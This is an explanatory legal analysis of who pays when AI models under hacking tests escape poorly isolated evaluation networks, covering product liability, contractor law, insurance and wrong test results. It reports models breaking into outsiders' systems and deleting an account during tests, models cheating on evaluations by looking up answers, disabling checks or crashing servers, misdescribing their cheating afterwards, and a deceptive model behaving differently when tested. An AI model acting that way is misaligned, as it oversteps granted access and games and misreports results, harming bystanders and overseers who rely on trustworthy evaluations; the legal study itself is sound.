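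According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several U.S. senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. A vendor that runs a model on its own tasks could well count as a user.

### Whether a test environment is a product

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of strict and fault-based rules that varies by state, though it is often called strict. US courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, and Ramakrishnan says no state court has clearly settled the question.

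He also explains that product liability does not cover harm from models that a company uses internally, because nobody has sold or distributed them. An unreleased model under test is in a similar position. The vendor does sell something, but it looks more like a service than a product, particularly when the vendor's own staff set up the network and run the tests.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, is clearer. It treats software as a product even when customers use it online, but excludes information and "services as such". This produces different answers for the four jobs that vendors do:

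| Vendor's job | Probable position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Supplying test sets | The software is a product; the written answers are information |
| Hosting the environment | The software is a product, even if the vendor hosts it |
| Running the tests | A service, so not covered by itself |
| Judging the results | A service that provides information, so not covered |

The environment could also be a component of the model, since the Directive's definition includes items "inter-connected with" a product. This reading seems strained, because the model works and reaches customers without the environment.

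If the environment is a product, showing a defect may be fairly easy. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. Containment is one purpose of an environment sold as isolated. Courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case.

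A vendor may have a defence if a model escapes through an unknown flaw. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A claimant would reply that the model's discovery of the flaw during the test is good evidence that it could have been discovered.

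### Who can claim under the Directive

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, which excludes most outsiders. A company cannot claim for a database that a model has damaged. The Directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, and neither pure financial loss nor a privacy violation is enough for a claim. A private individual whose personal files a model had destroyed might succeed, but not if they could restore the files at no cost. The person whose account Claude deleted may have come closest to having a valid claim, depending on what the account contained.

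The Directive would not help that person anyway, because all the known intrusions happened too early. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

A vendor that never placed its environment on the market may still fall under the Directive, which also covers a product's first commercial use in the EU and defines a manufacturer to include a company that makes a product for its own use. Location is a more serious problem for claimants. If an Israeli vendor hosts tests outside the EU for a Californian developer, it probably neither supplies the environment on the EU market nor puts it into service there, even if the victim is in Paris.

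The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower still. According to UK Human Rights Blog, it protects only consumers and does not cover software, although the Law Commission is reviewing it. The European Commission proposed a separate law that would have applied similar rules to AI harm suffered by businesses as well, but withdrew it in 2025.

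## Dividing the loss between vendor, developer and insurer

An outsider with a good claim against a small vendor may still go unpaid if the vendor lacks the money. The vendor Irregular has about 35 employees, while its customers include some of the richest companies in the world, so the outsider's lawyers will want to sue a developer too. US law normally protects a company from liability for an independent contractor's carelessness, but the exceptions are broad. Where both companies are liable, state law decides who bears the share that the vendor cannot pay. Contracts and insurance policies then shift the loss among the vendor, the developer and their insurers.

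### Why a developer does not automatically answer for its vendor

An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's. In *Privette v. Superior Court (Contreras)* (1993), the California Supreme Court gave two traditional reasons for this. The hirer has no right to control how the contractor does the job, and the contractor can include the cost of precautions and insurance in its price. The second reason applies to a vendor only for ordinary accidents. Irregular could cover those by charging a few dollars more per run, but no realistic price would cover a very large accident.

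The court also quoted a remark that the rule now matters mainly as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". One exception covers a hirer that was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor. A New York state judge wrote in a ruling that this is not a true exception, which makes sense because the hirer is then liable for its own carelessness. A claim of careless selection against Irregular's customers looks weak, because few other vendors could do the work and several leading developers had already used Irregular.

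Another exception applies to work that carries a special danger, which lawyers call "peculiar risk". *Privette* traces it to nineteenth-century cases such as *Bower v. Peate* (1876), in which an English landowner hired a contractor to demolish a house and build another with deeper foundations. The digging undermined the neighbour's house, and the landowner had to pay. The courts wanted injured strangers to be compensated even if the contractor was insolvent, and they thought it fairer for the person who benefited from the work to bear the risk. Both reasons apply strongly to a developer that hires a small company to test a dangerous model.

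The California Supreme Court requires "a special, recognizable danger arising out of the work itself", one that a reasonable person would recognize as needing special precautions. The danger does not have to be unusual or especially great. A hacking test with the misuse filters off seems to qualify easily, since Anthropic itself says such a test is safe only if the vendor contains it.

The special-danger exception is more useful to outsiders than the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which does not apply if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. The exception is meant for those cases, so it helps the outsider that a closed network would have prevented the Irregular intrusions. Under the exception, the developer can be liable without being careless itself, but the outsider must still prove that the vendor was careless.

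One obstacle is that the hirer is not liable for "collateral" negligence, which is carelessness in an operative detail of the work rather than in its general plan or method. A developer could argue that a network setting is an operative detail, but that argument seems weak because isolation is the main precaution that makes such a test acceptable. Choosing a fictional company name without properly checking the domain looks more like a detail, though the court admitted that the line is "shadowy".

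The more serious obstacle is the type of loss. Section 413 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the court quotes in *Sievers v. McClure*, refers to a risk of "physical harm", so an outsider whose only loss is the cost of investigating copied data has the same difficulty suing the developer as suing the vendor. The English exception is even narrower. In *Biffa Waste v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal confined it to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions the contractor takes, which would exclude most tests that a closed network makes safe.

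### The prompt, the network and the transcripts

The remaining exception concerns control that the hirer keeps. Courts developed it largely in construction cases, and *JLB Builders, L.L.C. v. Jose Hernandez* (2021) illustrates how narrowly they read it. Hernandez was working for a concrete subcontractor on a high-rise project in Dallas when a tower of steel reinforcing bars came loose from the ground and fell on his legs. He sued the general contractor, JLB, which set the overall schedule, inspected the site for safety every day and required workers to wear harnesses in some situations.

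The Texas Supreme Court held that JLB owed the injured worker no duty. To owe such a duty, a hirer must control the means, methods or details of the work that caused the injury, and JLB had not told the subcontractor how to brace the tower. A hirer that imposes safety rules owes only a narrow duty to make sure the rules do not increase the danger.

The network settings in the Irregular tests correspond to the braces. A developer can compare itself to JLB if Irregular alone decided how to isolate its machines, but the developer's position is weaker if it specified or approved the settings. The Texas Supreme Court distinguished an earlier case in which a general contractor had expressly approved a faulty fall-protection system and so owed a duty. A contractual right to control the details also creates a duty, even if the hirer never uses that right. Both a developer's liability and a finding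 that Irregular was careless could therefore depend on the unpublished setup instructions.

The prompt is different because Anthropic says it used its own. If a reasonable developer would have stated the scope, Anthropic was itself careless to leave it out, and the contractor rule does not protect it. The false statement about internet access is easier to excuse if Anthropic reasonably relied on what Irregular had told it. OpenAI says its model was also told, falsely, that it was offline, but does not say who wrote that statement, so the same argument may not work against every developer.

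The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has held that control requires more than a general right to stop the work, inspect its progress or receive reports, so access to the transcripts does not amount to control. What the developer learned from the transcripts matters more. Under *JLB Builders*, a general contractor owes a duty if it knows of an unsafe condition and specifically approves the work anyway. A developer would fit that description if it read a transcript of Claude inside a stranger's database and then ordered more runs in the same environment.

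Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic and Irregular each thought the other was checking the logs, but if they did, both have a supervision problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and "who, if anyone" was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained that the company's previous reply had not answered the question.

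The law of retained control unfortunately discourages developers from reading more transcripts, because a developer that learns of a danger then has to act on it. But ignoring the transcripts is also risky, because a court would probably expect more of a developer than the building-site cases suggest. A general contractor can reasonably leave a subcontractor to supervise its own workers, whereas it was the developer's own model that broke into the outsider's systems.

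### When the vendor cannot pay

Suppose an intrusion costs an outsider $1,000,000. A jury finds the vendor 60 per cent at fault and the developer 40 per cent, but the vendor can pay only $200,000. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole loss, and the outsider can collect from whichever can pay. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its share.

| | Joint and several | Several only |
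|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer pays | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Outsider recovers | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Outsider bears | Nothing | $400,000 |

The vendor cannot pay $400,000 of its share. Under the first rule, the developer pays that amount on top of its own $400,000. It has a right to recover the excess from the vendor, called contribution, but this right is worthless if the vendor has no money left. Under the second rule, the outsider bears the shortfall.

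Joint and several liability seems the better rule for model tests, though it can be harsh on a defendant that was only slightly at fault. The developer chose the vendor and could have required it to carry insurance, while the injured outsider did not know the test was happening.

California applies this rule to most of the losses at issue. The California Supreme Court explained in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992) that every culpable defendant was liable for the full amount until 1986, when voters changed the rule for non-economic damages such as emotional distress. Repair costs, lost earnings and loss of the use of property are economic damages under California's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, so the old rule still applies to them. English law also generally makes each defendant liable for all the damage it helped to cause, and lets the defendants divide the loss among themselves under the Civil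 Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Chapter 33 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* sets out a mixed system. A defendant normally owes only its own percentage of the damages, but owes the whole amount if its share of the fault exceeds 50 per cent. In the example, the vendor would be liable for everything, which does not help the outsider, and the developer would owe only $400,000. If the percentages were reversed, the outsider could collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer.

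A shared vendor can complicate the outsider's position in Texas. Suppose three developers' models damaged the same website, and the jury put 40 per cent of the fault on the vendor and 20 per cent on each developer. No one's share would exceed 50 per cent, so no one would owe more than their own share. The outsider would receive $600,000 from the developers but only $200,000 of the vendor's $400,000 share, and would lose the remaining $200,000 even though three very rich companies were at fault.

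The Texas code also lets a defendant ask the jury to assign part of the fault to someone the outsider has not sued, but that finding does not make the absent party pay anything. A developer could therefore reduce what it owes by blaming an Israeli vendor that has not been sued. An outsider suing in Texas would be wise to name the vendor as a defendant too, even if the vendor has little money.

### What a contract can and cannot move

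A contract between a developer and a vendor determines which of them ultimately bears the cost, but it cannot take away a third party's right to sue either one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the victims in the 2026 incidents as outside the "contractual chain". It adds that several parties with diverging interests hold the evidence, which makes it harder for a victim to learn what the companies had agreed.

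*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outside assessors access to private information, they typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public. Some details are known. For example, Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Since August, Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to conditions on isolation, scope and monitoring. The published conditions do not mention who pays if a partner breaks them. OpenAI promised in August to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credential handling and the conditions for stopping a test.

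An indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses or legal costs, would usually determine who pays. The obvious arrangement is for the vendor to indemnify the developer. In the California example, however, the developer pays $800,000 and the vendor has already spent its last $200,000, so the promise would help the developer only if the vendor had insurance that covered the indemnity.

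An indemnity from the developer to the vendor would protect outsiders better. If the developer agreed to pay the vendor's liabilities to outsiders as they fell due, the vendor could meet its full $600,000 share, and the outsider would recover the whole $1,000,000 even in a several-only state. A vendor can fairly argue that the developer removed the filters and receives most of the benefit of the test. The developer would object that a vendor has less reason to close its network if somebody else pays for the losses from leaving it open. A reasonable compromise would make the vendor pay the first part of any loss and exclude recklessness from the indemnity.

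A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can claim from the other. If a contract caps the vendor's liability at the $300,000 it earned in fees, the developer may be unable to recover more than that, but the outsider hurt by the test can still claim $600,000 from the vendor. Caps also have legal limits. For example, Section 1668 of California's Civil Code makes a clause unenforceable if it exempts a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury.

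A security warranty is a promise that the environment meets certain conditions, for example that no test machine can reach the internet. If the promise is false, the developer can usually claim for breach of contract without proving that the vendor was careless. A clear warranty would also have left much less room to argue about whether Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other. The outsider normally cannot enforce the warranty but could use it as evidence that the vendor knew isolation mattered.

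Audit rights let the developer check that the vendor is keeping its promises. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a right to inspect does not by itself make the developer responsible for the vendor's work. Developers' lawyers may therefore prefer a contract that lets the developer inspect the network but not control its settings. JLB's contract similarly denied it any power over how the subcontractor carried out the work. The Texas Supreme Court relied on those terms in rejecting Hernandez's claim, although he had not signed the contract.

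A contract is evidence of who had control, so it can weaken an outsider's case without binding the outsider. Such wording is probably legally sensible, but it is poor safety practice. An engineer who finds an open network during an inspection should be able to stop the test. Under the Fifth Circuit's standard, a general right to stop work doesn't amount to control, so the developer could keep that power at little legal risk.

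### One occurrence or several

If a vendor has few assets, the amount an outsider can collect may depend mainly on the vendor's insurance. Liability policies usually have a retention, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, and a limit on what the insurer pays for each occurrence. An aggregate limit caps the insurer's total payments over the policy period. The number of occurrences therefore affects how much the vendor and the insurer each pay.

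A vendor's policy might have a $250,000 retention per occurrence, a $5 million limit per occurrence above that, and a $10 million aggregate limit. Suppose the vendor's tests cause four outsiders to lose $2 million each, or $8 million in total. If the losses count as one occurrence, subtracting one retention leaves $7.75 million, and the insurer pays only the $5 million limit. If they count as four occurrences, the insurer subtracts $250,000 from each loss and pays $1.75 million four times, or $7 million.

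For smaller losses the effect is reversed, and the insurer pays more if they count as a single occurrence. If four outsiders each lose $300,000, the insurer pays $950,000 for a single occurrence, which is the $1.2 million total minus the $250,000 retention. If each loss is a separate occurrence, the retention applies to each one, so the insurer pays $50,000 per loss, or $200,000 in total.

| Each of four losses | Insurer pays if one occurrence | Insurer pays if four |
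|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $550,000 | Nothing |
| $300,000 | $950,000 | $200,000 |
| $1.5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |

Under this policy, the vendor wants the four equal losses treated as a single occurrence if each is below $1.5 million, and as separate occurrences if each is above that amount. The insurer wants the opposite. An outsider dealing with an insolvent vendor shares the vendor's interest, since the insurer's payment may be most of the money available.

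Irregular has said publicly that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Its spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to The News International's *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Under a policy like the example, this position would favour Irregular if the losses were modest, but its insurer could quote it to limit the payout if they were large. Irregular's policy is not public, and nothing suggests that it had insurance in mind when it made the statement.

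Most US courts count occurrences by the cause of the losses rather than the number of victims. Irregular has a fairly good argument for a single occurrence if one setting left every exercise connected. Its same-day correction supports this, since a central setting is easier to fix quickly than a series of separate mistakes. The insurer of a vendor with small losses would argue for several occurrences, stressing the different scenarios, models and routes out that Anthropic disclosed over a period of months. It could also argue that the name clash and the unreachable target in the January exercise were separate causes.

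Both arguments are plausible because they rest on different points in the same chain of events. For insurance purposes, the open network seems the better choice, since without it neither a badly chosen name nor a missing target would have harmed anybody. But that conclusion would change if Irregular's staff had set up each exercise separately and forgotten the isolation controls each time.

Policy wording can override all of this. After two aircraft destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001, its leaseholder and insurers disputed whether the attack was one occurrence or two. Juries found one occurrence for insurers whose form combined losses from "one series of similar causes", and two for several others whose form left "occurrence" undefined. Vendors are also likely to rely on errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes and often count claims instead of occurrences. These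 policies commonly treat claims from related mistakes as a single claim, so Irregular's description would fit the contract more easily.

When developers share a vendor, one fault can bring claims from several developers and several outsiders at once, all of which would draw on the same policy limits. A vendor with four large customers therefore needs a higher limit than one with a single customer, even if its tests are equally safe. If a developer requires the vendor to add it to the policy as an insured party, as companies often do in construction, the developer's own defence costs may use up money that would otherwise go to the victims.

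An outsider may also have its own cyber insurance, and its insurer could pay first and then sue the vendor or developer to recover the money. That would make litigation more likely than the size of each victim's loss suggests, because an insurer can afford lawyers and may have paid more than one victim of the same fault.

### Exclusions and cover for AI in 2026

A policy that excludes AI won't cover a loss caused by AI, however high its limit. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of the technology. The definition quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any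 machine-learning model that can create content such as text or code, so it applies to Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

The exclusion is optional, as Jones Day (2026) explains, so a vendor has to check whether its insurer has added it. Even without it, standard general liability forms would probably not have covered most of the known losses from the Irregular tests, because they don't treat electronic data as tangible property. The exclusion would matter much more if a model damaged machinery or shut down hospital equipment.

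Jones Day, another law firm, thinks AI-related losses may fall under cyber or technology errors-and-omissions policies instead, depending on the loss. Those policies are probably a vendor's main protection, so an exclusion in them is far more damaging. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion of liability for the use or development of AI, which the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for errors-and-omissions and other policies. A policy with that wording could cover almost nothing for a company whose whole business is running AI models.

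Insurers had not settled on a common approach to AI exclusions by the summer of 2026. An expert quoted by Carrier Management (2026) expected some insurers to take advantage of the uncertainty by covering AI risks for an additional premium, and thought policyholders' bargaining at renewal would influence how widely insurers adopted the exclusions. A large developer has more bargaining power than a vendor with 35 employees, so it might get better terms by buying cover for a whole testing programme, including its vendors.

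Fenwick sees insurers moving away from policies that don't mention AI, sometimes towards express cover but more often towards exclusions. Express cover is much safer for a vendor, which could run out of money before a dispute over what a silent policy means is settled. The policy should name tests with reduced safeguards and intrusions into third parties' systems, since one that covers only bad advice to customers would leave out the people harmed in 2026.

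Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. They also propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who follow established good practice, provided this does not leave a "liability gap". To avoid such a gap when the law excused a vendor that hosts tests, a developer or an insurer would have to pay the injured third party.

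## Liability for a wrong test result

Suppose a vendor reports that a model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer releases the model with light safeguards, somebody uses it to grow a dangerous pathogen, and people fall ill. A more careful test would have found that the model could give such help. The test harmed nobody, so the vendor's liability depends on what it reported and who was entitled to rely on the report.

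If a test result is wrong, the vendor might face claims from the developer that bought the report, an investor who read it, or a patient who had never heard of it but was harmed by the model. No court appears to have decided such a claim about an AI model. But accountants, product laboratories and ship surveyors have long issued certifications that affect people who didn't pay for them, and courts have generally been more willing to compensate those people for physical injury than for lost money.

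### The developer that paid for the test

A developer can sue the vendor for breach of contract, and its losses might include the cost of withdrawing the model and compensating victims. Unless the contract guarantees a correct result, a vendor normally promises only to test with reasonable care and skill, so the developer must show that the vendor fell short of that standard. Any liability cap in the contract will normally limit the damages.

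The developer would also have difficulty showing that it reasonably relied on the vendor's result, because it trained the model, probably ran its own tests and decided how much the vendor could see. If those tests pointed to a dangerous ability, the developer can hardly claim that it was reasonable to trust the vendor's three-day test instead.

If the vendor overstates a model's danger, the developer mainly loses profit from a delayed release, and commercial contracts often exclude claims for lost profit.

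### Investors and regulators

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche certified a balance sheet that falsely showed the company Fred Stern to be worth just over $1 million. Touche knew that Stern would show the document to banks and other creditors, according to Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*. One lender, Ultramares, relied on it and lost its money when Stern collapsed.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) rejected a lender's negligence claim against the accounting firm Touche. He wrote that accountants might face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" if they had to pay strangers for honest mistakes. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*, which quotes the passage, adds that the ruling did not protect Touche from a fraud claim. It also would not protect a testing vendor from a fraud claim if the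 vendor reported a result it did not believe.

Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had allowed a bean buyer's claim against a public weigher. The seller had hired the weigher, who overstated the weight, and the buyer paid too much. The difference was that the weigher knew exactly who would pay based on the certificate.

Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts falls between the two cases. It makes a professional liable for carelessly giving false information if the claimant belongs to a limited group that the professional meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide. The claimant must also have lost money by relying on the information in roughly the kind of transaction the professional had in mind. Page (2017) points out in *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla, et al* that the client's reliance is not enough.

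In the leading English case, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in an electronics firm after reading its audited accounts, then took it over. The accounts allegedly showed a profit where there had been a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty of care, because the audit's legal purpose was to help shareholders supervise the firm's management, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

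An investor who reads a vendor's report on the vendor's website would probably lose under all these rules, because dangerous-capability tests are usually meant to help a developer decide how to protect a model, not to help investors value the company. But if the developer tells the vendor that a particular lender will use the report to decide on a loan, Section 552 would probably cover the lender. A vendor that doesn't want this responsibility should object before it delivers the report.

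A regulator usually has no financial loss to claim, so its remedy would have to come from a statute. The regulator would also struggle to show that the test report changed its behaviour. According to the Belfer Center, policymakers had taken up only 40 of 211 adverse findings from outside evaluations, and only one case involved binding action. The effect of a false all-clear is even harder to trace, because the regulator responds by doing nothing.

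An injured member of the public may have a stronger claim against a vendor if a regulator relied on the vendor's test result. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If officials had to consult a vendor's report before a model's release, the vendor would find it hard to deny that the public depended on the report.

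### Testing for other people's safety

Section 324A of the same Restatement deals with services that protect third parties. It applies to a person who agrees to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary for someone else's safety. If they do it carelessly, they are liable for the resulting physical harm, provided that one of these conditions is also true:

- their carelessness increased the risk;
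- they had taken on a duty that their client owed to the victim;
- the client or the victim relied on the service.

The victim therefore doesn't need to have read anything. Justice Holly Kirby of the Tennessee Supreme Court wrote that the "vast majority" of US jurisdictions apply this section to careless inspections that lead to physical injury.

The closest precedent for a testing company's liability is *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (Steel, 1967). In 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at a Virginia apartment complex when a colleague's extinguisher exploded and injured him. Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a nonprofit that tests products for fire and other hazards, had listed the model as meeting its standards. Hempstead had no contract with UL, but Judge Steel refused to dismiss his claim against it. He reasoned that careless approval of the design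 would have increased the risk to users. He also noted that the local fire code let officials rely on UL's listing when choosing extinguishers for apartment buildings.

In this ruling, Steel only assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been careless, and sent the case to trial. Later accounts sometimes overstate the ruling. For example, Fybel (2003), in *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, describes it as a finding that UL was liable.

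Raymond Dekens had repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died with a cancer caused by asbestos. UL had certified such appliances against fire, electric shock and sharp edges, but it won *Dekens* because it had never undertaken to check whether they released asbestos. A biosecurity vendor could similarly argue that it never tested the model's hacking ability. It could not use that argument if it had tested for the danger that later hurt someone.

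A tester may also escape liability when it reports an alarming result only to its client. In 1971 and 1982, an engineering firm tested a factory in Reading, Pennsylvania, and both times found emissions of beryllium, a toxic metal, well above the federal limit. The firm told the factory's owners but not the neighbours, one of whom alleged that the emissions had given her a serious lung disease. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc*, Freedberg (2011) held that the firm owed her no warning because it had agreed only to test and report to the owners. However, he quoted a federal appeals court's view that neighbours could sue if the firm had tested or reported carelessly. On this reasoning, a vendor that accurately tells a developer about a dangerous ability has met its duty, even if the developer ignores the result and the public never hears of it.

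The wording of a report also affects liability. In *Grogan*, a party guest fell from a deck when its railing collapsed. Before the house was sold, a home inspector had reported problems with the deck's floor but not with its railing. The guest relied partly on section 311 of the Restatement, which covers physical harm to third parties when someone acts on false information given carelessly. The court rejected that claim because the inspector had never stated that the railing was safe. A certificate declaring a boiler safe would be different. A vendor's statement that a model "does not have" an ability seems closer to the boiler certificate, while a report that omits the ability seems closer to the deck inspection.

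Courts also differ on what it means to increase a risk. The court in Steel compared the danger with what it would have been after a careful test. Many other courts compare it with what it would have been with no test, and by that measure a vendor that misses a danger has usually not increased the risk. In those courts, the victim would do better to argue that the developer relied on the report when it released the model.

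Section 324A fits the pathogen example fairly well. A vendor that tests for biological dangers knows that its work is meant to protect people outside the developer's company. Courts have applied the section's principle to people hired to look after workers' safety. The Arkansas Supreme Court applied it to safety inspectors in *Wilson v. Rebsamen Ins., Inc* (1997), and the law firm Severson & Werson reports a similar California ruling on safety consultants.

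The section applies much less well to a wrong result about hacking. If criminals use the released model to steal a company's data, the company has probably suffered no physical harm, so it cannot recover under section 311 or 324A. It cannot recover under section 552 either, because it never relied on the report.

### Ships and breast implants

English judges have been more protective of organisations that certify safety. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a ship carrying metal cargo, developed cracks in its hull. A surveyor for a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition, called for permanent repairs but accepted temporary ones after the shipowner objected. The ship sank about a week later with cargo worth about $6 million. The cargo's owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the rest.

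In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that a classification society's surveyor had been careless but rejected the cargo owners' claim against the society. International rules already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and a new claim would have upset that division. The judges also stressed that the society was a nonprofit working for safety at sea, and they feared that liability would make such societies more defensive.

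The last two reasons apply better to a nonprofit such as METR than to a commercial vendor such as Irregular. The main reason applies to neither, since no comparable rules divide losses caused by a released AI model. *Marc Rich* also concerned lost cargo rather than personal injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. An English court might well follow *Perrett* if a wrong test result led to illness or death.

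The breast-implant litigation shows that a certifier's liability can depend on exactly what it certified. The French manufacturer PIP secretly filled its implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group, had audited PIP's quality system so that PIP could sell the implants in the EU. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had the implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

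In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that TÜV had no general obligation to make surprise visits, examine the implants or read PIP's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device did not comply, TÜV had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court agreed that the audit's purpose was to protect patients, but left damages to national law.

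National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court ruled against Schmitt. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. France's top court, however, held in 2018 that the failure to review PIP's raw-material records was a fault, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019). In 2023 the French court overturned all or part of three later appeal judgments and sent the case to a court in Lyon, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*.

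A vendor is in a position like TÜV's if a developer gives it a weaker version of the model than the one the developer later sells. The vendor probably need not assume its customer is lying. But if the transcripts contain signs that something is wrong, *Schmitt* suggests the vendor should investigate before it signs the report. The analogy is limited because PIP needed the certificate to sell its product, whereas frontier developers can generally release a model without a vendor's approval.

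### How an open network spoils the result

A test result can also be wrong because the model had internet access and looked up the answers. CAISI found cases of this when it searched its old transcripts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) gives minimum estimates of the share of runs in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Test set | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
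| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

The highest figure does not involve the internet, so closing the network would not solve the whole problem. The Cybench average also obscures a difference between models, since CAISI found three successful look-ups by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model. If GPT-5 had tried each of the 40 puzzles once, three false successes would have raised its score by 7.5 percentage points. The real effect may have been smaller, because the number of attempts varied.

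Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating on hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. Asking the models about their behaviour afterwards was unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that cheating can invalidate a result in the worst case, and that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

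Cheating normally makes a model look more capable than it is, which harms the developer rather than the public. But testing on an open network can also make a dangerous model look safe. Vendors often compare a new model with an older one, and if the older model looked up answers, the new one may appear to be no more dangerous. A model may also break into a real company's database during a test and still fail the task because the flag it was meant to find isn't there, so its score would understate the hacking ability it had shown.

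Stricter rules can cause the same error. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that a test that forbids legitimate methods may fail to measure what the model could do in a realistic setting. CAISI therefore decided to run its coding tests offline but to let models in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. It published this advice in late 2025 and also recommended reviewing transcripts for cheating. A vendor that has since reported scores without reviewing the transcripts would have trouble arguing that the problem was unknown.

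### Tracing an injury back to the report

A victim who proves that the vendor was careless must also show that a careful test would have prevented the injury. This means showing that the test would have found the model ability that the attacker used, that the developer would have responded, and that the response would have stopped the attacker.

Suppose a claim depends on three steps with chances of 80, 60 and 70 per cent, each assuming that any earlier steps happened. Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 34 per cent (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). A jury that considered each step separately might therefore accept a claim that a judge who considered the whole chain would reject.

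The hardest step to prove is probably that the developer would have acted on a correct report. Casper and colleagues found few public responses by developers, so a vendor could argue that a correct report would have changed nothing. The victim would need internal documents showing that the developer had planned to add protections if the test found the ability.

### The vendor's defences

A vendor will say, correctly, that failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only a lower bound on ability, and that a test for misuse works only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding dangerous uses. Apollo Research (2026) adds that a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless and behave differently after release.

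The vendor can also defend itself with simple statistics. If a model succeeds at a task 3 per cent of the time, a test of 100 independent attempts will record no successes about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). An attacker who then made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes. After such a test, the vendor could accurately report that all 100 attempts failed, but not that the model cannot do the task. The defence therefore protects a vendor only if it reports its results precisely. It does not apply if the vendor's own broken software caused every attempt to fail.

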